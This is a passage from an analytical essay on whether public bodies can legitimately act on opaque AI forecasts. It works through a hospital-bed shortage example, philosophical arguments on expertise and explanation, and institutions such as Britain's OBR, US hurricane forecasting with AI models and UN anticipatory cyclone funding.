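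Reliability can also vary from place to place. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but only a fraction of its results matched local doctors' judgement in South Korea and Denmark. Reliability can depend on the exact question too. One neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death, which was accurate because hospitals had been sending such patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who took the forecast as a reason to send them home could have killed them.

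The thermometer analogy has a related weakness. An inspector can check a doubtful thermometer against another one in a minute, because the food has a temperature now, but nobody can check a December forecast of January's bed shortage until January.

### How can a layperson choose an expert?

Deferring to experts is only sensible if officials have some way to choose them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something she can't judge herself. He suggested five kinds of evidence, and they don't all work equally well when one of the experts is a model:

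| Evidence | Human expert | Language-model forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Does she answer her rival's objections? | Weak: the same model can argue fluently for either side |
| Agreement | Do other experts think the same? | Weak: many forecasters share models and news sources |
| Appraisal by other experts | Qualifications and reputation | Useful if independent testers publish their results |
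| Interests and biases | Who pays her, and what does she want? | Still useful, but applies mainly to the vendor and the staff who word the question |
| Track record | Often missing | Useful, and much easier to collect |

Goldman warned that agreement counts as evidence only if it is partly independent. If a guru's followers would repeat whatever he told them, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion, and the same is true of ten runs of one model.

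Track records help laypeople because many predictions become easy to check once the date arrives. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still look up on the right day and see whether there is an eclipse. A board member with no training in epidemiology can count how often the hospitals filled up after a forecast of a 30% chance that they would.

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends nearly the same five questions to policymakers, for cases where they can judge whom to believe but not what to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, doubts that a layperson's attempts to choose between experts reliably lead to a better justified judgement. This doubt is plausible when she can compare only credentials and debating skill, but much less so when she has hundreds of scored forecasts. The board also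 can't suspend judgement, because doing nothing in January is a decision too.

The table shows a weakness in the third premise. Even if a virologist has never published a scored forecast, a minister can ask the virologist's colleagues about her and watch her answer critics. To judge an opaque model, the minister must rely almost entirely on its record and on independent tests. A short record is therefore a bigger problem for a machine than for a human adviser.

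### Does being right give anyone the right to decide?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepted that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denied that this gives them any right to rule. He called the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". He thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view. People could reasonably reject rule by any particular group of experts, since its members may share biases nobody has yet identified.

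Estlund's objection mostly doesn't apply to a forecaster that only informs the board, because such a forecaster rules nobody. Believing an estimate is different from obeying an order. Estlund also argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make good decisions, so he has no reason to want elected governments badly informed. His objection would apply if the board let the vendor set the threshold, or if a ministry required every hospital to act on the forecast and nobody could overrule it.

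John Danaher based a related objection on Estlund's in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that relying on algorithms makes both harder. He thought that resisting such systems could mean giving up real benefits, and he doubted that people could adapt well enough to keep a meaningful role.

One reply to Danaher's objection is that citizens never took part in epidemiologists' calculations either. They argue about how long people should wait for a new hip and how many deaths in corridors would justify a longer wait, and a forecast doesn't settle either question. Language models may help them take part, because a patients' group can now buy a rival forecast for a few dollars instead of hiring a modeller. But if the group's forecast is 14% and the board's is 30%, and neither can be explained,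 the two sides have a poor basis for debate because neither can say what the other has overlooked. Danaher's objection therefore has some force even when the forecast is only advice, and it has more force when the decision depends more heavily on the forecast.

### Can power be legitimate if nobody can explain it?

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that good results alone can't justify power. The right people must use it, in the right way, and a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether they do. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter wardens at random, tells only the wardens and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. Lazar thinks the warden has no authority over you, even though the town did appoint him, because he can't show it.

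This objection applies to advisory forecasts because Lazar is concerned with the whole system that produces a decision. But it doesn't require a technical account of the model. The board could answer much of it by explaining who authorised it to cancel operations, what it asked the forecaster, which data it used, whether small changes in the data alter the result, and who chose the threshold. If some of this has to stay secret, the board can explain it privately to elected representatives. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which builds on Lazar's work, calls opacity a defect in legitimacy but doesn't require every output to be open to detailed analysis.

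Lazar also responds to London, arguing that people would have good reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator even if he made excellent decisions. Lazar thinks people tolerate unexplained treatments in medicine because researchers can test them in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients share the goal of recovery.

The hospital case meets only some of these conditions. The authority can check its admissions forecasts every week. But the director may fear headlines about crowded corridors more than another month of pain for patients who need new hips, so her interests don't fully match theirs. This is a reason to let outsiders test the forecasts, but not to prefer a worse forecast.

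Lazar also describes someone who bases every decision on horoscopes and, by luck, does well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them, and he thinks the same of a community that relies on models nobody understands. The comparison fits a tested forecaster poorly, because the board, unlike the horoscope reader, has good evidence that the forecasts will be accurate. Still, a community that knows only that forecasts are usually right understands its own decision less well than one that also knows why. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so the board can treat this as some loss of legitimacy and weigh it against the harm that a better forecast prevents.

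### What does the patient deserve to know?

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, focus more on the person a decision affects. They argue that giving that person reasons respects her as someone who can understand and judge them. Their argument expressly covers predictions that only assist officials, so it applies to the board even though people made the decision.

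Sarid and Ben-Zvi think an agency that explains a model's design but not its prediction acts much like the official in their example. She refuses someone a benefit, and when he asks why, she explains only how she was appointed, which laws give her the job and how carefully she avoids bias. Everything she says may be true, but he still doesn't know why he was refused.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that people who ask an official to explain a decision want to know which facts she thought counted in favour of it, not how her brain works. This is their answer to defenders of opaque models, who often reply that human brains are black boxes too.

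This distinction helps the board. It can tell a patient that it cancelled her operation because there was a 30% chance of running out of beds and her hip could safely wait. Both reasons support the decision, and she can dispute them. She can't learn why the chance was 30% rather than 15%, so some of the objection remains, but the forecast wasn't a judgement about her. The objection is much stronger against a model that moves her to the back of the queue because it gives her a 4% chance of getting worse. That forecast is about her, and without an explanation she can't tell whether the model left out something important.

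Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that relying on an opaque forecaster is often justified despite the drawbacks, but they worry more about what happens when many agencies do it. The sociologist Max Weber described modern life as "disenchanted", meaning that people believe they could find out how things work if they wanted to, even if they never do. If opaque predictions influenced benefits, policing, immigration and hospital care, that belief would no longer be true of government. Each agency might reasonably decide that its own forecaster adds little to the problem, and nobody would be responsible for the combined effect. This is a serious argument for preferring a forecaster people can understand when it is nearly as accurate as an opaque one.

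In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone argues that AI doesn't relieve public bodies of the duty to defend their reasoning, and can make that duty harder to meet. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, for example, the civil servants who reviewed suspicious claims received a risk score but no information about what had caused it.

The best reply is that a public body can outsource an estimate and still decide for itself how to use it. The Dutch officials had to judge whether a particular family had cheated, and a bare score gave them nothing to investigate. The board has to judge whether a 30% risk justifies a month's delay, and it can defend that judgement without knowing how the model works. But Cofone's objection applies in full if the board's only defence is that the machine gave 30%. Blackman's review of the debate in medicine similarly finds a compelling case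 against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### A probability can contain value judgements

Many of these replies assume that the forecaster supplies a fact and the board supplies the values. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner questioned whether science can separate the two. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

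Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do, just as the forecaster supplies *p* and the board compares it with *C*/*L*. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements come in earlier, while scientists are still producing the evidence. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify unclear slides of rat liver. They risked a false alarm if they counted a doubtful slide as a tumour, and a missed danger if they counted it as healthy. The final percentage doesn't show which risk they preferred.

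A bed forecast involves similar choices. The question is about "staffed beds", so someone must decide whether a nurse can staff six beds or eight. With eight, the region has more staffed beds, and the forecast for the same epidemic might fall from 30% to 14%. A finance director and a nurses' union would probably prefer different definitions.

Developers make such choices too. If they train a model to optimise its Brier score, a forecast ten points too high is penalised as much as one ten points too low, although the two errors have very different consequences for a hospital. Coglianese and Lehr, despite their optimism, accept that designing an algorithm involves trade-offs that require policy judgement and that an agency must justify.

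The choice of what to forecast may matter most. If the board asks only how likely the hospitals are to overflow, it gets a number for the harm that cancelling might prevent, but not for how many waiting patients will fall, lose their jobs or become addicted to painkillers. The briefing would then favour cancelling even if every forecast in it were perfectly calibrated. The board has to take responsibility for which questions it asks, even if it defers to the machine for the answers.

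### Three versions of the hospital case

The arguments support different conclusions depending on the machine's track record and the time available. In each version below, the machine forecasts a 30% probability without a usable explanation, and the board's threshold for cancelling the whole month is 20%.

| Premise | Long record | Short record | Short record in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prevents harm | Good evidence that it will here | Unknown | Unknown, but delay may also cause harm |
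| Reliability can be shown without explanation | The authority has shown it | Possible, but not yet done | Possible, but there is no time |
| Governments already defer to experts | A close comparison | A weak one, because the main test is missing | Still weak, though human experts may have little to go on either |

Suppose the forecaster has covered similar hospitals for several winters, and events it rated near 30% happened about that often, while the epidemiologist's estimates were usually too low. The board may then adopt the forecaster's 30%. It would be hard to defend letting people die in corridors because the board preferred estimates that someone could explain but that had repeatedly proved worse. The board still has to choose the question and threshold, and give patients its reasons. It also has to check that the forecaster's record still applies, because an unfamiliar virus or a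 new version of the model could suddenly make much of that record irrelevant.

**A short record.** The forecaster is new and has answered only a few relevant questions. Suppose the board thinks the risk is 30% if the machine is as good as its supplier says, and the epidemiologist's 12% if it isn't. If *c* is the board's confidence in the supplier, its overall estimate is

12% + *c* × 18%.

This passes 20% only if the board is more than 44% confident. A few good forecasts and a persuasive rationale hardly justify that.

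The short track record weakens the second premise most. An authority can show that it is reliable without an explanation, but this forecaster hasn't done so. The first premise then gives the board no reason to defer, since an inaccurate forecaster can cause harm as easily as prevent it. The short record also weakens the third premise, because a track record was the best of Goldman's tests for a model. The board should treat the 30% as a reason to investigate. If it is only October, the board can test the forecaster for two months before deciding.

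Suppose a new virus is spreading, the board must decide by Monday, and the machine has a short track record. The epidemiologist can only put the risk between 10% and 40%. The urgency rules out more testing and makes a temporary step attractive, but it doesn't make the machine any more reliable.

The board could cancel only the first week's operations, at a cost of 0.5 million, and then look at the new admissions. Assume that these will show clearly whether the wave is coming. If it is, the board cancels the rest of the month, and its total loss is 2 million instead of 10 million. If not, it loses only the 0.5 million. Cancelling the first week is therefore worthwhile if

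2*p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) < 10*p*,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 6%. The epidemiologist's whole range is above that, so the board can act without deciding whether to believe the machine. The same approach could work in an ordinary winter if admissions figures gave enough warning.

Some emergency decisions can't be divided into steps. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that an agency facing real uncertainty, or a need for speed, may rely on what they call second-order reasons, such as a principle of precaution. They don't think this excuse covers machine predictions in general, because an agency that follows a prediction is acting on whatever the model found in the data, even though it can't explain what that was.

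The board should therefore say honestly that it acted because it couldn't rule out a disaster in time, a reason that a patient can understand and challenge. Citing the computer's 30% forecast as the reason would imply that the forecast is reliable, which nobody has yet shown. The board should also set an end date for any emergency use, or staff may still be relying on an untested forecaster next winter out of habit.

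## How have public bodies made forecasts answerable?

Long before language models existed, public bodies acted on forecasts that outsiders couldn't easily check, and some built institutions to deal with the problem. Britain has an independent office that forecasts the public finances. The US weather service scores its hurricane forecasts every year, and United Nations agencies release disaster money when a forecast passes a threshold they agreed beforehand.

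### Britain's budget forecaster

Until 2010, British chancellors published their own economic forecasts and had an incentive to make them optimistic. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) now produces the official forecasts twice a year. The law gives it complete discretion over its methods, and the chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its leaders without the consent of Parliament's Treasury Committee. The government may reject a forecast, but its fiscal charter then requires the chancellor to tell Parliament why. So far, chancellors have adopted the OBR's forecasts.

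The OBR must also assess its own accuracy at least once a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three forecasts of government borrowing in the financial year 2024–25 with the actual figure of £152 billion:

| Date of forecast | Forecast borrowing | Spending | Tax and other receipts | Actual borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (a pandemic scenario) | £116bn | £216bn above forecast | £180bn above forecast | £36bn above forecast |
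| March 2023 | £85bn | £101bn above forecast | £35bn above forecast | £66bn above forecast |
| March 2024 | £87bn | £64bn above forecast | Almost exactly as forecast | £65bn above forecast |

The oldest forecast came closest on borrowing, but only because unexpected inflation raised both spending and receipts, so its large errors on each mostly cancelled out. Judged on borrowing alone, it would rank above a forecast made the month before the year began.

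The OBR attributes much of the later error to inflation and interest rates that stayed high after the energy shock of 2022. But a new government also raised departments' budgets in October 2024. The OBR couldn't allow for that in March, because it has to base its forecasts on the current government's policy. The hospital forecast has the same problem when the board cancels the operations.

An organisation that explains its own errors may judge itself too leniently, so it matters that outsiders can challenge it. Some economists think the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) underestimates how much extra public spending boosts growth, and two of them said so in evidence to MPs. The OBR tested the criticism against growth in 2025, found it unlikely to be right for that year, and promised to look again when it has more data.

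Independence doesn't protect a forecaster from bad inputs. In October 2024 a review by the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) found that the Treasury had known of about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets and hadn't disclosed it before the March forecast. The OBR also couldn't make a chancellor ask for a forecast. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced £45 billion of tax cuts without one, and the pound and government bonds fell sharply. Under a law passed in 2024, the OBR can now publish an assessment of any very large tax or spending package, whether or not the chancellor wants one.

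Richard Hughes, chair of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), resigned in December 2025 after people were able to open its Budget forecast online before the chancellor's speech. No OBR chair has lost the job because a forecast was wrong, even when the error was £65 billion. This seems reasonable, since the OBR could have prevented the leak but had no control over most of the causes of that error.

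### AI models in hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's path and strength every six hours, up to five days ahead, and puts the name of the forecaster on duty at the bottom of each forecast. In 2025, its forecasters could consult AI weather models during the hurricane season for the first time. A traditional model solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere. An AI model starts from the same current conditions but applies patterns learned from decades of past weather, and it runs much faster.

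The National Hurricane Center ran the new models beside the old ones before relying on them. Staff and outside partners tested the new models first, and forecasters then began to use them as one source among many while they gained experience, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. The older models kept running, which is useful even if the new ones turn out to be better, because the two types make different kinds of error.

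After the season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts on identical cases. The table gives the average error in a storm's position, in nautical miles. The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses only the storm's motion and the behavior of past storms.

| | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | East Pacific, 1 day | East Pacific, 3 days | East Pacific, 5 days |
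|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| European physics model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US physics model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 71.6 | 230.9 | 403.7 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

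DeepMind's model beat both physics models at every range shown, and often beat the official forecast, although the forecasters could see its output. Hogsett had urged the public to focus on the official forecast, saying it was more skilful than any single model. His agency nevertheless published figures that contradict this claim at several ranges. The five-day figures are weak evidence because the 59 forecasts were made six hours apart and come from only a handful of storms.

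The model did less well on wind speed. It roughly matched the official forecasts in the Atlantic but was worse in the East Pacific, where its average error three days ahead was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for the official forecasts. The gap between track and intensity performance was even wider for Europe's AI model. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), it showed great promise on storm tracks in 2025 but predicted intensity worse than a simple average of past storms would have. An agency that had tested only its track forecasts might have trusted its intensity forecasts too. The model's developers introduced a correction in August 2026.

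By early September 2026, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, Local 10 reports. Based on the errors of 2025, a 30% improvement would be about 50 nautical miles. In October, three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted when Hurricane Isaias would make landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics models predicted it at least a day too late, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, so DeepMind's lead for the season is based largely on Pacific storms.

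The Center keeps human forecasters who are less accurate than the AI model partly because it deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every few hours, and a county can't order an evacuation in the morning and reverse it in the afternoon. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smaller average error, but its predicted track jumped about while the official one moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former head of the Center's forecasters, thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. The need for consistency is a good reason to smooth a forecast, but it gets weaker as the gap in accuracy grows, and the Center may eventually do better by smoothing the AI model's output.

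The National Hurricane Center, not Google, issues hurricane warnings, normally 36 hours before dangerous winds arrive, and state or local officials decide on evacuations. The Center also has performance targets under a 1993 law on government performance. In 2025 it narrowly missed its target for Atlantic storm tracks two days ahead, with an average error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52. It missed its wind speed target by more, with an error of 13.7 knots against a goal of 10. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this mainly to an unusual share of storms that strengthened very fast. Errors in the baseline forecasts also rose, which supports that explanation.

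### Paying out before the storm

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund normally pays for relief after a disaster. Since 2020 it has also paid out $147 million early, under agreements that fix the trigger, the activities and the amount in advance, according to CERF (2025). When Hurricane Melissa approached Cuba in October 2025, the scheme there activated within four minutes of the forecast reaching the trigger.

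Mozambique activates its cyclone plan when a forecast made between 96 and 6 hours before landfall shows winds above 119 km/h. On 9 February 2026, the forecast winds for Tropical Cyclone Gezani were 120–140 km/h. The government activated the plan, and the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) immediately received $1.35 million, according to WFP's *Anticipatory Action Activation Mozambique*. Under the plan, more than 1.5 million people received warnings and 800 evacuees received a week's food.

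Gezani passed close to the coast of Mozambique five days later without making landfall. It killed four people and affected about 9,000, but under the terms of the trigger it was a false alarm.

Without an agreed rule, an auditor would ask the official who released the money why she had trusted that forecast. When there is a rule, the official can show that the forecast wind speed passed 119 km/h and that a government technical council confirmed the activation. The auditor can then ask the people who wrote the rule why they used wind and not rain, and why they chose 119 km/h, roughly the speed at which meteorologists start to call a storm a hurricane, rather than a figure based on the damage that winds do to local houses. Madagascar used a different trigger for the same cyclone, 166 km/h within 100 km of the coast, which shows that other rules were possible.

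One false alarm is little evidence of whether the rule is good. If each dollar of early aid saves *b* dollars when a storm hits and nothing when it doesn't, the rule breaks even when one activation in *b* is a hit. CERF cites an estimate by the UN's food and agriculture agency that early action returns up to seven dollars for each one spent. At seven dollars, the rule would break even with six false alarms for every hit, while at two, half the activations would have to be hits. The agency receives some of the money, so an auditor should test its estimate as well as the wind speeds.

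A single country would need decades to build a record, because these schemes are for shocks that happen once every three to five years. The fund had 25 schemes active or in preparation in November 2025. If all were running and each had a one-in-four chance of activating in a given year, about six would activate; eight did in 2025. Pooling results across countries speeds up learning about the approach in general, but results from a drought in Guatemala can't be used to judge whether 119 km/h is the right threshold for Mozambique.

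The rule leaves some room for judgement. The Mozambique Red Cross had also begun to act before Gezani. It stopped handing out buckets and soap when later forecasts weakened, as its own plan allowed, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society implements anticipatory actions*.

In December 2020, the Red Cross and its partners had departed from the trigger in the other direction, acting when the forecast for a storm called Chalane was 117 km/h, just under the trigger of 120 km/h then in force. They acted because Mozambique's meteorologists warned that the storm might strengthen quickly and the area was still recovering from an earlier cyclone. Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’* reports that the storm did less damage than forecast, but that the 1,500 households helped used the same skills and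 supplies when another cyclone came weeks later. Red Cross staff wrote the account, which concludes that the decision was worth it.

The 3 km/h difference was almost meaningless as evidence, since the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speeds were off by about 20 km/h on average in 2020–24. But an override makes officials answerable for the individual decision again, as it should. Mozambique wouldn't really have a rule if officials could always find a reason to pay when the forecast is below the trigger.

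The people who set the trigger also have to revisit it. The fund's head typically endorses a scheme for an initial two years. In June 2025, Mozambique's government held a national review of its first activations for cyclones, according to Anticipation Hub's *Mozambique holds its first national after-action review of anticipatory actions for cyclones* (2025).

### How the three compare

| | OBR | US National Hurricane Center | Mozambique's cyclone scheme |
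|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Protected by law | A government agency, but outsiders can score its forecasts | A French weather office supplies the forecast and gets none of the money |
| Scoring | Yearly, on few outcomes | Yearly, on hundreds of forecasts | Reviews after activations, which are rare |
| Explanation | Detailed, including the causes of past errors | Forecasters explain their reasoning, but not why an AI model gave its answer | The rule is simple enough for anyone to follow |
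| Human override | The chancellor may disagree but must tell Parliament why | Forecasters may depart from any model | A council confirms the activation, and agencies can adjust their plans |
| Remedy | Better methods next time | Better methods next time | A better trigger next time |

The arrangements are weakest in the last row, because none of them routinely compensates people harmed by a bad forecast. In the United States, a court awarded $1.25 million to the families of fishermen who had drowned in a storm that the weather service failed to forecast, partly because of a broken buoy. An appeals court overturned the award in 1986 because federal law protects the government from claims over its policy choices, including how it maintains its buoys. This immunity may be necessary for candid forecasts, but it left the families with no real protection except the quality of later forecasts.

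### Programmes that governments dropped

Government programmes for forecasting political events have been shorter-lived. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency planned a market in which traders could bet on events in the Middle East. Two senators called it a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 until about 2020. In Britain, the Cabinet Office launched a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020, and more than a thousand officials took part in its first year. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by a former Treasury adviser, says that Britain has since closed its internal prediction market too.

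Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed US national-security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). They found that bureaucratic politics hindered the use of forecasting platforms, that decision-makers had little interest in probabilities, and that many people didn't know what the platforms could do. These obstacles seem to have mattered more than poor accuracy.

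The former Treasury adviser gives a similar account from inside government. Senior officials often didn't know which questions to ask, and a minister's private office would probably send back a briefing as too technical if it contained a bare percentage. In the essay, the adviser argues that nobody in government cares whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. Numbers are useful because they expose disagreement, such as when two people who both said "likely" turn out to be 40 points apart. The adviser now runs an organisation that sells this kind of help, but the argument matches the hospital case. If the epidemiologist's forecast is 12% and the machine's is 30%, finding out what each assumes about staffing is more useful than a slightly better Brier score.

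Accuracy still matters. If the threshold is 20%, those two numbers lead to opposite decisions, and discussing assumptions openly won't show which is right. Assumptions are also harder to expose with a language model, because its stated rationale may leave out factors that affected the forecast.

The surviving institutions produce forecasts that people need to make particular decisions. A chancellor can't easily present a Budget without the OBR's forecast, and coastal towns need to know when to evacuate. No decision depended on the prediction markets in this way, and nobody had to read the forecasts on Cosmic Bazaar.

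### What would work for one-off events?

Suppose a foreign ministry asks a language model in January whether an ally's government will fall by June. A separate unit with some of the OBR's independence could word the question and run the model, so that a minister couldn't keep asking until she got a forecast she liked. If she then rejected the forecast, she could give her reasons to a parliamentary committee, in private if necessary. Both steps are possible even if the model doesn't have a long track record.

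The ministry could also run the machine alongside its analysts, but it would learn less from the comparison than the Hurricane Center did. The Center could compare 170 one-day forecasts in a single season. A ministry might have 20 comparable questions a year, which is enough to identify a very poor forecaster but too few to tell which of two decent ones is better.

The OBR also has few outcomes to check its forecasts against, and one way it deals with this is by examining the components of its errors. The ministry could do the same by asking for separate forecasts of events that might lead to a collapse, such as a coalition partner leaving by March or the budget vote failing. The outcomes of these events would be known sooner and would show where the forecast went wrong, even if the model can't produce an explanation. A forecast could still be right by luck, as the £116 billion forecast was.

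Automatic triggers transfer least well to political forecasts. Almost everyone agrees that a cyclone is bad and that warning people is cheap, but officials may disagree about whether a foreign government's fall would be a loss. They don't always need to settle that. If one official would act at 15% and another at 40%, both would act on a forecast of 60%, and they would disagree only if the forecast fell between their thresholds. They could also agree that 15% triggers something cheap and reversible, such as updating the embassy's evacuation plan, and leave sanctions or troop movements to a fresh decision.

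Whatever the threshold, publishing a forecast can also affect whether some events happen. A published 40% chance that a bank will fail could start the run that makes it fail, whereas a cyclone doesn't change course because of a forecast. People who want the money or the sanctions also have a reason to plant news that pushes the forecast over the threshold. For such events, the ministry would have to keep the trigger confidential while it is in force and let an oversight body examine it, which gives up some of the openness that makes Mozambique's rule easy to defend.
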